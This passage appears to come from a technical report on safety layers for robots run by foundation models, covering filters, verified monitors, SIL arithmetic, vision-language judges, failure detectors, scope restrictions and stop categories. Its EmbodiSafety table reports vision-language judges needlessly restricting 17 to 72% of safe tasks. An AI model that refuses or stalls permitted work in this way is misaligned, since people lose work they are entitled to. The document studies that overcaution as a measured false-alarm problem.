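The matrix B(s) depends on the robot's state s. Near a table, it removes the downward part of the motion and keeps the sideways part. Drift compensation accounts for changes that happen without a command, and error correction pushes the robot back if a disturbance has carried it out of the set. The model produced commands 15 times a second, while ATACOM recalculated its terms 60 times a second, because the arm can reach a boundary in the time between two commands from the model.

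The method needs the robot's state and a model of how commands change it. Someone must also write each safety condition as a smooth mathematical function. Tölle and colleagues covered the arm with imaginary spheres and required each sphere to stay outside boxes around the obstacles. Image segmentation and depth cameras can produce the boxes automatically, but the researchers drew the boxes themselves for the experiments to make them reliable.

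A Franka arm ran the model π0, fine-tuned on about 300 demonstrations of putting fruit and balls into a box. Without the filter, the arm often hit the table or knocked over obstacles, even when it completed the task. With the filter, it broke none of the constraints. The average success rate stayed about the same. It rose in the easiest task, because keeping the gripper off the table improved its alignment with the fruit, and fell slightly in the two tasks with obstacles. With the filter, successful attempts took 24 s instead of 26 s in the easiest task and still took 22 s in the hardest. Picking up a ball about 10 cm from a large cardboard box took 30 s instead of 23 s.

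In the other experiment, a model called Octo controlled a KUKA arm playing air hockey. The constraints kept the mallet on the table, the wrist and elbow above it, and every joint within its range. In 500 simulated attempts at each of five training stages, the filtered arm stayed within these limits and scored about as often as the unfiltered arm. The unfiltered arm kept breaking the limits, although all its training demonstrations were safe. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025), a shorter paper by the same group, reports that in tests with the physical arm, the unfiltered model's violations grew with further training and it scored less often than the filtered one.

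These results are good evidence that a filter can enforce fixed geometric limits on a foundation model with little loss of task performance. Neither experiment included a person or an obstacle that moved unpredictably. Tölle and colleagues say their main limitation is that the constraints must be known in advance, which matters most for hazards that depend on what an object is.

### The assumptions behind a filter's guarantee

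The guarantee for any of these filters has the same form. The robot stays in the safe set provided that:

- it starts inside the set;
- it moves as the model predicts, to within a known error;
- the sensing error stays below the margin built into the set;
- the motors and brakes can always carry out at least one permitted command.

Nothing in the list concerns the learned controller, which may command anything, so the guarantee is attractive for a robot whose behaviour nobody can specify. The engineer still has to justify every item for the real robot.

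*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) shows how much protection a safety filter can provide when some of the assumptions behind its guarantee fail. The filter surrounds the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and uses a barrier condition to keep them away from a moving object. In theory, it prevents every collision with a stationary object whose position is known exactly. In simulations with cameras and mostly moving objects, it reduced the share of attempts that disturbed the object from 66% to 27%, and the share in which the robot touched it from 54% to 13%. Task success fell slightly, from 63% to 61%. On a small physical arm, contacts fell from 11 in 16 attempts to 3 in 16.

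Poor sensing explains only a minority of the remaining collisions. When the object moved 30 cm away during the task, the filtered arm disturbed it in 22% of attempts when the filter used cameras and in 18% when it received the object's exact shape and motion. The filter also predicts the arm's joint motion only approximately and does not cover the elbow or upper arm. If no command satisfies all the constraints, it carries out the model's original command and logs the event. A safety layer would instead have to bring the arm to its safe state, which in some tasks may not be a standstill.

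The moving objects in these tests travelled at 50 mm/s. The filter updated their position every quarter of a second, so they moved about 12 mm between updates. A person walking at 1.6 m/s would move 0.4 m in the same time.

The worked separation distance depends on assumptions of the same kind. The table changes one at a time and recalculates the distance.

| Wrong assumption | Assumed | Actual | Distance needed |
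|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 1.09 m |
| Extra error in the person's position | None | 0.3 m | 1.39 m |
| Stopping time | 0.3 s | 0.5 s | 1.51 m |
| Reaction time | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 1.61 m |
| Person's speed | 1.6 m/s | 3 m/s | 1.65 m |

Suppose somebody asks the robot to carry a heavy vice, and the arm now needs 0.5 s to stop. The scanner still triggers the stop at 1.09 m. Even if the sensor makes no error, leaving the whole 0.2 m margin available, the person and the arm collide after 0.47 s, while the arm is still moving the vice at about 0.25 m/s. That is five times the speed Bricher and Müller permitted near the head. Every component worked as specified, but the specified stopping time was for a lighter load.

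### A monitor with machine-checked logic

The decision logic between sensor and brakes can also contain mistakes. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) presents a monitor for people and robots working together. It is written in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, so the proofs are about the same code that runs.

The monitor receives the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether a person is present, whether there is an emergency signal, and the robot's operating mode. It compares the measurements with four stored limits: a warning distance, a stopping distance, a maximum speed and a maximum force. From these it assigns one of four risk levels, each with its own response:

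| Risk level | Response |
|---|---|
| Safe | Continue |
| Warning | Reduce speed |
| Danger | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency stop |

Rashid proved that the monitor never chooses a response its policy forbids for the current risk level, always chooses the mildest permitted response, and lets the robot continue unrestricted only at the "safe" level. Rashid also proved that an additional violation can raise the risk level but never lower it. These results hold for every possible combination of inputs, while tests would cover only some. Rashid also ran the monitor on seven scenarios. In one, the force was excessive but the person was at a safe distance, and the monitor triggered a protective stop.

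The proofs take the limits and sensor readings as given, so they hold for every configuration, even one with a stopping distance of 1 cm. If the scanner misses a person and reports the workspace empty, the monitor lets the arm continue, and the proofs still hold. Each decision depends only on the readings at that moment, so the proofs do not show that the arm will stop before it reaches a person. That depends on the reaction and stopping times in the separation formula. The monitor has not yet run on a robot or with live sensors.

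A careful reviewer could check the logic by hand, so the proofs add only modest assurance here. They would add more for a monitor with dozens of interacting conditions. For the workshop robot, they could support Littlewood and Rushby's claim of possible perfection, but only for the decision logic. The compiler, operating system and processor would need separate evidence.

### Why a proof does not provide a SIL

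A proof about a filter or monitor shows what follows if its assumptions hold. It contains no failure rate, so the proof and a safety integrity level (SIL) claim about the equipment that runs the logic cannot replace each other.

Suppose the workshop robot relied on a perfect filter running on its main computer. Under the IEC 61511 rule for control systems without a SIL, an analyst could not assume fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for that computer. At that rate, the robot could make up to 0.04 harmful contacts in a 4,000-hour year, 40 times what the company tolerates. Agarwal's filter would also fail the independence test, because on the physical arm it shared a laptop and an external camera with the learned controller.

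Moving the filter to a safety-rated controller with 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour would meet the hardware target. But if the stored stopping time is wrong, the arm will still hit people as often as before when it carries the heavy load, and the hardware failure rate will not include those accidents.

Bricher and Müller point out that a designer can claim a performance level or SIL only if the reaction time in the separation formula is the worst case, including delays caused by hardware faults. They measured each network for 300 s and took the longest delay, which is useful for comparing networks but is not a worst-case bound. Manufacturers guarantee the response times of conventional safety scanners and controllers.

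The workshop robot can use both kinds of protection. The safety controller enforces a fixed stopping distance, calculated for the heaviest load and the highest speed it allows. A filter on the main computer keeps the arm away from that limit, so the safety controller stops it less often, but the assessor does not count the filter in the hardware calculation. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 standard also requires safety settings to have checksums and protection against unauthorised changes, and requires an instruction handbook that states response times and stopping distances. If the company later fits a heavier gripper, its engineers can check those figures and recalculate the 1.09 m.

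## Writing trip conditions for open-ended behaviour

A robot arm can stay within every limit on distance, speed and force and still injure someone. It can hand a person a knife blade first or put a soft toy on a hot stove. In a laboratory, it can pour bleach into hydrochloric acid without spilling any, and the mixture will give off chlorine gas.

An engineer could write a trip condition for any one of these dangers. For the knife, it might be "stop if the gripper moves a blade point first towards a person". The layer would then need a sensor that can distinguish a blade from a handle, which is harder to build than a distance sensor, but the condition is specific enough to test. The larger problem is that nobody can tell when the list of such conditions is complete.

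### Why the list of hazards does not end

Suppose the workshop contains 200 kinds of object, and the robot can do ten things with any two of them, such as putting one on top of the other. That makes 199,000 combinations. An engineer who spent five minutes on each would need about eight years of full-time work, and every new kind of object would add about 2,000 more combinations. The safety of many combinations also depends on circumstances, such as whether the stove is hot or whether the person receiving the cup is a child. If anyone can bring in a new object or ask for a new action, the list will grow while the engineer works through it.

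Screening instructions catches only some hazards. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) describes rule-based guards that intercept explicit hazards but struggle with household tasks where the instruction is neutral and the danger develops as the scene changes. "Put the toy on the stove" is a reasonable request while someone is mopping the floor and the stove is cold, but it becomes dangerous when someone else turns on a burner.

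Lists of hazards for testing vision-language-action models differ considerably. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) has eight families of formal rules, one of which limits the force between a held object and the furniture. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) has 66 basic scenarios and 13 hazard categories, which also cover dangers from the wording of a command or from what the cameras show. A hazard on a list may still lack a trip condition. The scenes in *SafeVLA-Bench* contain no people, and the paper acknowledges that human proximity, heat damage and real spills would need further signals and validated specifications.

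### What gaps in coverage do to the accident rate

The earlier PFH bound covers only accidents in which the equipment fails. Adding the demands that no trip condition recognises gives

accident rate ≤ demand rate × (1 − coverage) + PFH.

For the workshop robot, which makes 40 unsafe approaches a year, the table compares SIL 2 hardware, at 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, with SIL 3 hardware at a tenth of that rate. Over 4,000 hours a year, the SIL 2 hardware contributes 0.001 accidents and the SIL 3 hardware 0.0001, while the company tolerates 0.001 a year in total.

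| Coverage | Accidents a year, SIL 2 hardware | Accidents a year, SIL 3 hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.401 | 0.4001 |
| 99.9% | 0.041 | 0.0401 |
| 99.99% | 0.005 | 0.0041 |
| 99.9975% | 0.002 | 0.0011 |

At 99% coverage, better hardware reduces the total by only about 0.2%. Coverage of 99.9975% would meet the target only if the hardware never failed. If the company split the target equally between the two terms, it would need 99.99875% coverage and a PFH of 1.25 × 10⁻⁷.

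Using PFH let the company set a hardware target without knowing the demand rate. The coverage target brings the demand rate back, because even with perfect hardware

required coverage = 1 − tolerable rate / demand rate.

At four demands a year, the company needs 99.975%, and at 400 it needs 99.99975%. It also has to count more kinds of demand. The 40 a year were arm movements that would have ended in harmful contact. Blade-first handovers and toys on stoves come on top, each with its own frequency D and its own coverage c:

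accident rate ≤ D₁(1 − c₁) + D₂(1 − c₂) + … + PFH.

The scanner's coverage of blade-first handovers is zero. If one such handover a year would cut somebody, and the company applies the same target to cuts as to collisions, the rate of cuts from these handovers alone is 1,000 times the target.

Measuring coverage in service would take far too long. To show 99.9975% coverage with 95% confidence, the company would need about 120,000 demands without a miss, which would take 3,000 robot-years at 40 demands a year. Demonstrating the target without any safety layer would take just as long. A higher demand rate would not shorten the wait, because the fraction of demands the layer could miss would fall in proportion.

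Staging the demands is much faster, but an engineer can stage only the hazards that somebody has thought of. Suppose a monitor stops the robot in all 500 hazardous situations on a test list, but one in ten of the dangers that arise in the workshop is of a kind not on the list, and the monitor misses those. The test result would be 100% when the true coverage is 90%. More tests from the same list would make the company more confident in the 100% figure without correcting it.

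Four kinds of monitor let the safety layer respond to more than distance and force. For each, an assessor needs to know how it detects danger, how often it fails to, and how often it raises a false alarm.

### Written rules compiled into checks

Many workplaces already have written safety rules. According to *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), roboticists said in 2009 that they had no way to program Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which are written in ordinary English. Language models can now do much of the work of translating such rules for robots.

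Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, translate laboratory safety rules into checks on a robot's commands. A language model turns each rule into a record with six fields:

- the type of constraint;
- the substances or objects involved;
- the condition to check;
- the actions to which the rule applies;
- the severity of a violation;
- the response.

A rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach, becomes a record that applies to pouring, transferring and mixing. The record specifies that a command be blocked if the destination container already holds an incompatible substance. A compiler turns the record into a small program that runs between the controller and the robot. The language model has no part in the decision at run time, so an engineer can read and test each check beforehand.

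The checks need data on what is in every container, how much of it there is and how hot it is. A simulator supplies this data. In a real laboratory, somebody would have to label every beaker and keep the labels correct.

Yang and colleagues collected 203 rules from safety manuals, chemical hazard statements, reference works and experts, and paraphrased them into 812 training examples. They then replayed 100 simulated scenarios, 70 unsafe and 30 safe, through checks produced in several ways.

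| Source of the checks | Unsafe scenarios caught, of 70 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Text-pattern matching | 34 (49%) | 9 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 41 (59%) | 7 |
| Correct records from human annotators | 54 (77%) | 4 |

Even with correct records, the checks missed 16 unsafe scenarios, because the system had no type of check for hazards such as reactions that release heat. A better language model would not catch these, because someone has to notice the gap and write a new type of check. The 77% also covers only hazards the researchers thought to include.

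Translation was the weaker step for rules from unfamiliar kinds of sources, and the best version reproduced the exact condition for only 23% of them. It still reduced unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8% and false interventions from 11.3% to 6.2%, compared with checks written by the same language model without special training. Yang and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to correctly identifying which actions a rule applies to. In ordinary simulated laboratory tasks, interventions stayed at or below 0.5% and the robot's success rate did not fall. The other tests were also in simulation.

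Huang and colleagues, whose paired computing boards came up earlier, apply a similar method to the machinery standard ISO 13849. They prompt a language model to act as a senior functional safety expert and extract the relevant quantities from the standard. The result is a condition on the distance d to a person:

d ≥ maximum speed × signal delay + 1.5 × braking distance.

An engineer can verify this formula before the robot runs it. But it is another distance rule, so it adds no protection against knives or stoves. Huang and colleagues also propose checks for unauthorised objects and erratic human movements, although they mainly test the distance rule.

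A model can also write the rules. In the 2025 work on robot constitutions, generative models produce undesirable situations, write rules against them and amend the rules automatically. This probably covers more situations than a committee would think of. But the rules are in ordinary language, so another model has to interpret them while the robot is working.

### Vision-language models as judges

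A vision-language model can act as the monitor directly. It receives the camera image, the instruction and often the planned action, and returns a verdict such as "proceed" or "stop". The model may recognise an exposed blade pointing at a person as dangerous from the text and images it was trained on, without anyone having to write a rule about knives.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASIMOV-2.0, a test of this ability based on a database of injuries treated at about 100 American hospitals. The database gains roughly 500,000 reports a year. In one report, a three-year-old had taken a pill from a grandmother's pill case. The researchers used generative models to turn a selection of reports into 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos in which a safe situation becomes unsafe. Five people then answered safety questions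 about each scenario and video. Using hospital records makes the test depend less on what researchers can imagine, but it leaves out injuries that only a robot would cause.

The leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury in 92% of the written scenarios, on average. On video, GPT-5 scored 40 percentage points lower and Claude Opus 4.1 27 lower. When the prompt stated a particular robot's physical limits, such as how much it could lift, models also pointed to at least one forbidden object in 39% to 75% of the images.

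Newer models do better on some of this, but they clearly tend to raise false alarms. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,632 decisions, 1,092 from single images and 540 from sequences of frames. The model could proceed, refuse, ask a question or proceed with stated safeguards. In the sequences, it could also recover from a failure by itself or call a person. In the table, a miss means the model proceeded when it should have refused, asked, added safeguards or called a person. A needless restriction means it chose anything other than "proceed" for a safe task.

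| Model | Misses, images | Needless restrictions, images | Misses, sequences | Needless restrictions, sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.6% | 49.2% | 3.4% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.5% | 41.7% | 7.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.2% | 47.0% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, small enough to run on a robot | 64.7% | 1.9% | 23.2% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after safety training | 7.0% | 17.4% | 0.0% | 71.9% |

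The three large models almost never proceeded with a request whose purpose was harmful, so most of their misses were on acceptable tasks that needed a question, a safeguard or a person.

A judge with a 4.6% miss rate would be a real improvement on a scanner that misses every blade-first handover. If the workshop produced 40 such demands a year, the judge would reduce injuries from 40 to about 1.8, which is still about 1,800 times what the company tolerates. An assessor might reasonably credit such a judge with a tenfold risk reduction for the kinds of hazard in the test, if its mistakes did not coincide with the controller's.

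After training, the small model missed nothing in the sequences, but it restricted nearly three quarters of the safe tasks. A monitor that always stopped the robot would also miss nothing, so the two rates have to be read together. Even if all 540 sequences had been dangerous, zero misses would show only that the miss rate is below about 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

The benchmark cannot distinguish 99% coverage from 99.9975%, because experts do not agree closely enough on the correct answers. Three more experts labelled 320 of the examples without seeing the reference answers, and their majority vote agreed with the reference in 94.0% of the image cases and 91.7% of the sequences. This much disagreement is unsurprising for questions of judgement, such as whether a task needs a safeguard.

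If the robot is to carry on, the judge must also specify how to handle the risk, as well as choose the right kind of response. In the sequences that called for safeguards, GPT-6 Astra's proposed handling was inadequate in 27.1% of the cases where it had identified both the response and the risk correctly. A judge that can only stop the robot avoids these errors, but it stops every task that a simple precaution would have made safe.

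#### The time a judge takes to answer

Large models may answer too late to prevent a collision. In *RT-Safe*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) had eight vision-language models steer a simulated robot through city streets. In one condition the simulation paused while the model computed its answer, and in the other it kept running. In the most crowded setting, collisions rose from 3.31 per trip with the pauses to 40.68 without them, and about 84% of the latter happened while the robot was waiting for an answer. The prompts for the two conditions also differed, so timing may not explain the whole increase.

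Collisions rose to 62.0 per trip when reasoning effort was set above the default. Slightly fewer of them happened while the robot was carrying out an action, so its decisions had probably improved, but the longer waits outweighed this. One model, Fable, took 5.8 seconds to respond at medium effort, long enough for a person to walk more than 9 metres, and 51.9 seconds at a higher setting.

A model used as a judge has the same delay as the controllers in that experiment. Some models are designed to be faster. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that one such model for robots, which Google DeepMind introduced in July 2026, halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes once the area is clear. In a separate test of identifying when something happens in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, the model was 91.3% accurate, with an average error of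 0.96 seconds. If its error in detecting an approaching person were the same size, it would correspond to about 1.5 metres of walking, more than the workshop arm's entire separation distance of 1.09 metres.

A judge is therefore better suited to checking a plan before the arm moves. The workshop robot could wait two seconds for a verdict before it picks up a knife, while the scanner continues to protect anyone who walks up. The verdict can go out of date if the scene changes during the task, so the judge would have to repeat the check. The arm should stop if a new verdict does not arrive.

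### Detectors of failing or unfamiliar behaviour

Another group of monitors checks for signs that the controller is failing, without identifying a particular hazard. According to *SAFE* (2025), vision-language-action models complete 80 to 90% of familiar tasks but only 30 to 60% of new ones, so a robot that accepts open-ended requests will fail often.

The detector in *SAFE* takes numbers from the final layer of the controller's network, just before the network turns them into motion. A second, very small network converts them into a score for how likely the task is to fail. This second network is trained on recordings of successful and failed attempts, labelled only by outcome. In failed attempts at different tasks, the controller's internal numbers moved into the same region, so a detector trained on some tasks can work on others.

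The simulated tests kept some tasks out of the training data. On those tasks, the better of two versions had an area under the ROC curve of 78, meaning that it would give a randomly chosen failed attempt a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one 78% of the time. Guessing would give 50. Two leading methods that only measure how unfamiliar a situation is reached 66 and 71.

A detector with a score of 78 misses many failures. If the scores of failed and successful attempts followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 5% of the successes would catch only about 29% of the failures. The real curves may have other shapes, but a safety function needs to do far better than this under any plausible assumption.

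*SAFE* sets its alarm threshold by conformal prediction. This statistical method uses the scores of past successful attempts to find a limit that a new successful attempt's score will stay below with a chosen probability, such as 95%. At that setting, at most 5% of successful attempts cause a false alarm, provided that they are statistically similar to the earlier ones, which may not be true for a new kind of request. More importantly for safety, the guarantee does not cover failed attempts, so the detector could miss most of them and still satisfy it.

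*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) has the same limit and acknowledges it. Its detector raises an alarm only when the camera images look unfamiliar and the controller's possible actions are also highly uncertain. Either can occur in an attempt that succeeds, so requiring both reduces false alarms, but it also adds misses. If each signal caught 90% of failures and the two missed failures independently, requiring both would catch 81%. The paper proves a bound on false alarms but none on misses, because bounding misses would require data on failures, which its method deliberately does not use.

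In *RC-NF*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) monitor whether the robot's state and the object's path fit the task. They use a normalizing flow, a network that calculates how probable an observation is under the patterns it has learned. A very improbable combination, such as an object that stays behind while the gripper moves away, suggests something has gone wrong. The researchers built a test set with three common types of robot anomaly and also tried the method on real robots.

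All three detectors respond to failure or unfamiliarity, neither of which is the same as danger. A blade-first handover can count as a complete success under the measure used to label the training data, and it is also familiar if the recordings contain many such handovers. A missed grasp is a failure but usually harms nobody. The detectors are more useful for accidents that begin with a malfunction, such as a pot slipping out of the gripper. Even then, a detector that reads the controller's internal numbers is not independent of the controller, so an assessor could give it little credit as a separate layer.

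### Filters that use meaning or a learned model of the scene

A safety filter could also adjust the robot's motion to avoid a hazard such as a spill, instead of stopping the task. Kim and colleagues cite two lines of research on such hazards. Brunke and colleagues connect the meaning of objects to geometric limits, and Nakamura and colleagues learn the safe set from images.

Suppose the arm is carrying an open cup of coffee across a bench with a laptop on it. A semantic filter builds a map of the objects from camera images and uses a language model to identify dangerous relations between them, such as "cup above laptop". It turns that relation into a forbidden column of space over the laptop, and a control barrier function keeps the cup out. As in the earlier shelf example, the arm would have to slow down near the column and stop short of it, but it could still carry the cup around the column.

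The barrier condition can guarantee that the cup stays out of the column if the map and the arm's motion are accurate enough, but it cannot guarantee that the language model identified the right relations. If the model misses 5% of them, the filter very reliably enforces only the other 95%. False alarms are less disruptive than with a judge, because forbidding an empty cup from passing over the laptop only makes the arm take a longer route.

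Some dangers have no convenient shape. Whether coffee spills depends on how full the cup is and how the liquid moves, which no distance measures. A latent-space filter handles such cases with several networks:

1. One compresses the camera images into a short list of numbers, the latent state.
2. Another predicts how that state will change after each command.
3. A classifier, trained on labelled examples, recognises states in which the failure has happened.
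4. A further network estimates from which states the failure can no longer be avoided, a learned version of the reachability analysis described earlier.

The filter replaces or corrects any command that would take the robot into one of those last states. If it intervenes too much, as one filter did in the earlier open-bag experiment, the robot stays safe but doesn't finish the job, which is another form of false alarm.

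To measure missed hazards, engineers could use the replay method from the simulated car. They would run the robot without the filter on a test rig where spills do no harm, then repeat the same situations with the filter on. Spills that still occur are misses, and interventions in situations that ended without a spill when the filter was off are false alarms. The results would apply only to the liquid, container and kind of motion tested. Kim and colleagues warn that such methods degrade significantly when conditions differ from the training data, and that they often assume a complete or correct safety specification.

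The classifier also needs examples of every kind of failure it has to prevent. A filter trained only on coffee spills won't have learned to keep a toy off a stove. The networks remove the need to write a formula for a spill, but someone still has to decide that spills are a failure to prevent.

### Restricting the robot until the hazards can be listed

Combining monitors raises coverage, but not to the level the company needs. Suppose compiled rules catch 77% of a set of hazards and a judge catches 95.4% of the same set. If their errors were independent, the two together would miss about 1.1%, and 40 demands a year would still lead to 0.42 injuries a year. The company could instead change the robot's job so that fewer hazards arise.

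Google DeepMind's tests for robot models are moving some way towards this. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals* page, it tests whether a model refuses tasks that break operating limits, triggers protective stops, withholds tasks that the robot probably can't perform and asks people for help. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, describes such a test as necessary but insufficient, because the test does not determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The company has to decide that, and it can make the permitted range narrow.

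| Restriction on the workshop robot | Hazards it removes | What the robot can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Knives stay in a locked cabinet, or in sheaths that the gripper cannot remove | Handing over a bare blade | Cut anything or fetch a knife ready for use |
| It handles only 12 approved objects | Combinations nobody has reviewed | Help with anything new that a person brings |
| Moving mass, speed and force stay within the Class I limits of 10 kg, 250 mm per second and 50 newtons | Most injuries from being struck | Lift heavy parts or work quickly |
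| It cannot enter the kitchen or the chemical store | Stoves and reactive liquids | Cook, clean those rooms or fetch chemicals |

With 12 objects and four permitted actions on any pair, there are 264 combinations. At five minutes each, one engineer can review them in 22 hours. A thirteenth object adds 48 combinations, which take four more hours. Doubling the number of combinations to allow for hot and cold objects would still keep the review to about a week's work.

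In the accident formula, a restriction lowers the frequency of a hazard, so it helps even where coverage is zero. Suppose that, without restrictions, four blade-first handovers a year would injure somebody. Locking the knives away prevents these injuries as long as the cabinet stays locked. If people left a knife within the robot's reach on one in a hundred of those occasions, 0.04 injuries a year would remain, which is still 40 times the company's target. The enforcement of a restriction therefore needs to be as dependable as the safety layer.

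Physical barriers are usually the best way to enforce a limit. A raised threshold that the wheels cannot climb keeps the robot out of the kitchen whatever its cameras show. The safety controller can enforce a speed limit. The approved list of objects is harder to enforce, because something has to recognise what the gripper is holding. The company could keep approved objects in trays whose shape fits nothing else, or attach electronic tags to them that a separate reader checks.

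Restrictions in ordinary software leave larger gaps than physical barriers such as a locked cabinet. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a software layer between a robot's planner and its abilities that admits only the abilities approved for the current environment. In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during an action that had begun safely, the robot continued unsafely in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% without the layer. This is a useful improvement that does not require retraining the model.

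Even with restriction, there would still be 40 unsafe approaches a year unless the arm also becomes slower and lighter. For those approaches, however, the assessor can use ordinary safety engineering to list every way a scanner might miss a person, such as someone leaning over the plane of the laser, and deal with each one, because the list is short.

Restricting a foundation-model robot in this way removes much of what makes it attractive. Ai and colleagues talked a robot through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The task was unplanned, took place near a hot appliance and used an object outside any approved list, so a restricted robot could not do it. A restricted robot would still have some advantages over a conventional one. It could find its 12 approved objects in a cluttered room, understand a loosely worded request and try again after a failed grasp, without anyone having to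 program each motion.

How much this matters depends on the site. A workshop that mostly needs a few tools fetched and put away might lose little. In a family kitchen, the robot would meet new objects every day, and a list of 12 would rule out most of the tasks people would buy it for. Kim and colleagues are right that nobody can specify all the hazards of a robot that may do anything anywhere. Restriction is consistent with that argument because it limits what the robot may do and where.

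A company can also start with a narrow list and widen it. While the robot handles its 12 approved objects, a vision-language judge can examine people's other requests, which the robot does not carry out. Engineers can review the dangers the judge flags and add those they confirm to the list. The safety calculation includes no risk reduction from the judge, and false alarms take up only the engineers' time. Once the engineers have reviewed a new object and its combinations with the existing ones, the company can approve it.

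## Choosing the response to a trip and limiting false trips

A safety layer's response to a hazard can itself hurt someone. Stopping is nearly always right for the workshop arm, but for a robot that balances on two legs, or an arm carrying a pan of hot oil, a sudden stop may be more dangerous than continuing. The layer will also sometimes trip when there is no hazard, and people who have to restart a robot many times a day tend to find a way to disable the check that keeps stopping it.

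### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop:

| Category | What happens to the power | On the workshop arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off immediately | The brakes clamp the joints while the arm is still moving |
| 1 | It stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | The motors slow the arm, then the brakes hold it |
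| 2 | It stays on during and after the stop | The motors slow the arm and then hold it still |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the power off. The Universal Robots emergency stop described earlier is category 1, and the safeguard stop is category 2. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 has separate requirements for emergency stops, protective stops and a "normal stop", according to the summary in iTeh's *Robotics — Safety requirements*.

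A category 0 stop depends on the fewest parts, because no motor drive or program has to work once the power is off. A category 1 stop relies on the drives to slow the arm, and a drive may have failed, so the safety controller also needs a timer that cuts the power whether or not the arm has slowed. If the timer allows half a second and a faulty drive keeps the arm moving at 1 m/s throughout, the separation distance in the earlier example would have to grow from 1.09 m to 2.39 m, because the person and the arm both keep moving during the extra time. A controller that monitors the deceleration can cut the power as soon as the arm fails to slow as expected, which avoids most of that increase.

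A Category 2 stop relies on the drives to hold the arm still for as long as the stop lasts, so the safety controller has to keep checking for movement and cut the power if the arm moves.

### When stopping creates a hazard

Suppose a person approaches an arm carrying a pan of hot oil. A category 0 stop can jolt oil over the rim, and a gripper that needs power to hold on will drop the pan. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) quotes existing guidance that loss of power should not lead to loss of load. A gripper can meet this requirement with a spring that keeps it closed. A category 2 stop is gentler, but it leaves the arm holding the hot pan near the person, and if the arm stopped over a lit burner, the oil keeps heating.

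If the arm has pinned someone's hand against a bench, a stop in any of the three categories leaves the hand pinned, so the arm has to move off it. It could back away a few centimetres along the path it came by, which was clear a moment earlier. Letting the joints go limp is riskier, because the arm's weight may then rest on the hand. A manual brake release lets a colleague push the arm away, but only if one is there and knows how to use the release. So the safety layer needs at least two responses, with the force sensor triggering a short retreat and the scanner triggering a stop.

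A humanoid that balances on two legs has no safe way to lose power while standing. Prather and Keller, whose report comes from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, put the average current model at 163 cm and 66 kg. If such a robot toppled like a rigid rod of length L, its head would hit the floor at

v = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.63) ≈ 6.9 m/s.

That is nearly 28 times the "reduced speed" of 250 mm per second for industrial arms. A real robot's knees would probably fold and slow the fall, but 66 kg would still land on anyone or anything underneath. Prather and Keller mention pets, toddlers and elderly people.

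Most safety standards require that a stop introduce no new hazards. A humanoid in mid-stride may need to take another step or swing its arms before it can stand still, and either movement could hit the person it is stopping for. Prather and Keller argue that designers cannot prevent every hazard from instability in such robots, so they can only reduce the risk and assess what remains.

### Proposals for robots that have to balance

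Agility Robotics, an American company that makes two-legged robots for warehouses and factories, ran into the problem with its robot Digit. The company's *Built for the Real World* reports that it first added a safety controller outside the robot, and that Digit fell over if communication with that controller failed. Shutting down when the signal disappears is the right rule for the workshop arm, but it creates a new danger for a two-legged robot, which can fall.

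Agility then added an onboard safety controller and a category 1 stop, so that Digit could come to a controlled stop if it lost communication. The controller's functions meet PL d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. Even so, Agility kept every Digit it had deployed behind physical barriers.

Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 and intends it to work near people without barriers. *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the robot can stop or sit when people are close, and that it gives visible and audible signals before it moves. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. It has less far to fall from its knees. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000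 hours in customers' facilities, but the earlier models worked behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence about how the robot behaves around people.

Unlike a power cut, kneeling requires the robot's balance control to keep working. If a fault in the balance control caused the hazard, the safety layer would be relying on the equipment it is supposed to override. A separate, simpler program for sitting down would help, but it would need its own balance sensors and its own access to the leg motors to count as independent.

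Synapticon's *Humanoid Robot Safety* describes a response for a robot that has already lost its balance. The motor drives damp the joints so that they resist as they fold. Synapticon, which sells safety controllers for robots, calls this "Safe Guided Falling". It should soften the landing, but the robot still needs clear floor to land on.

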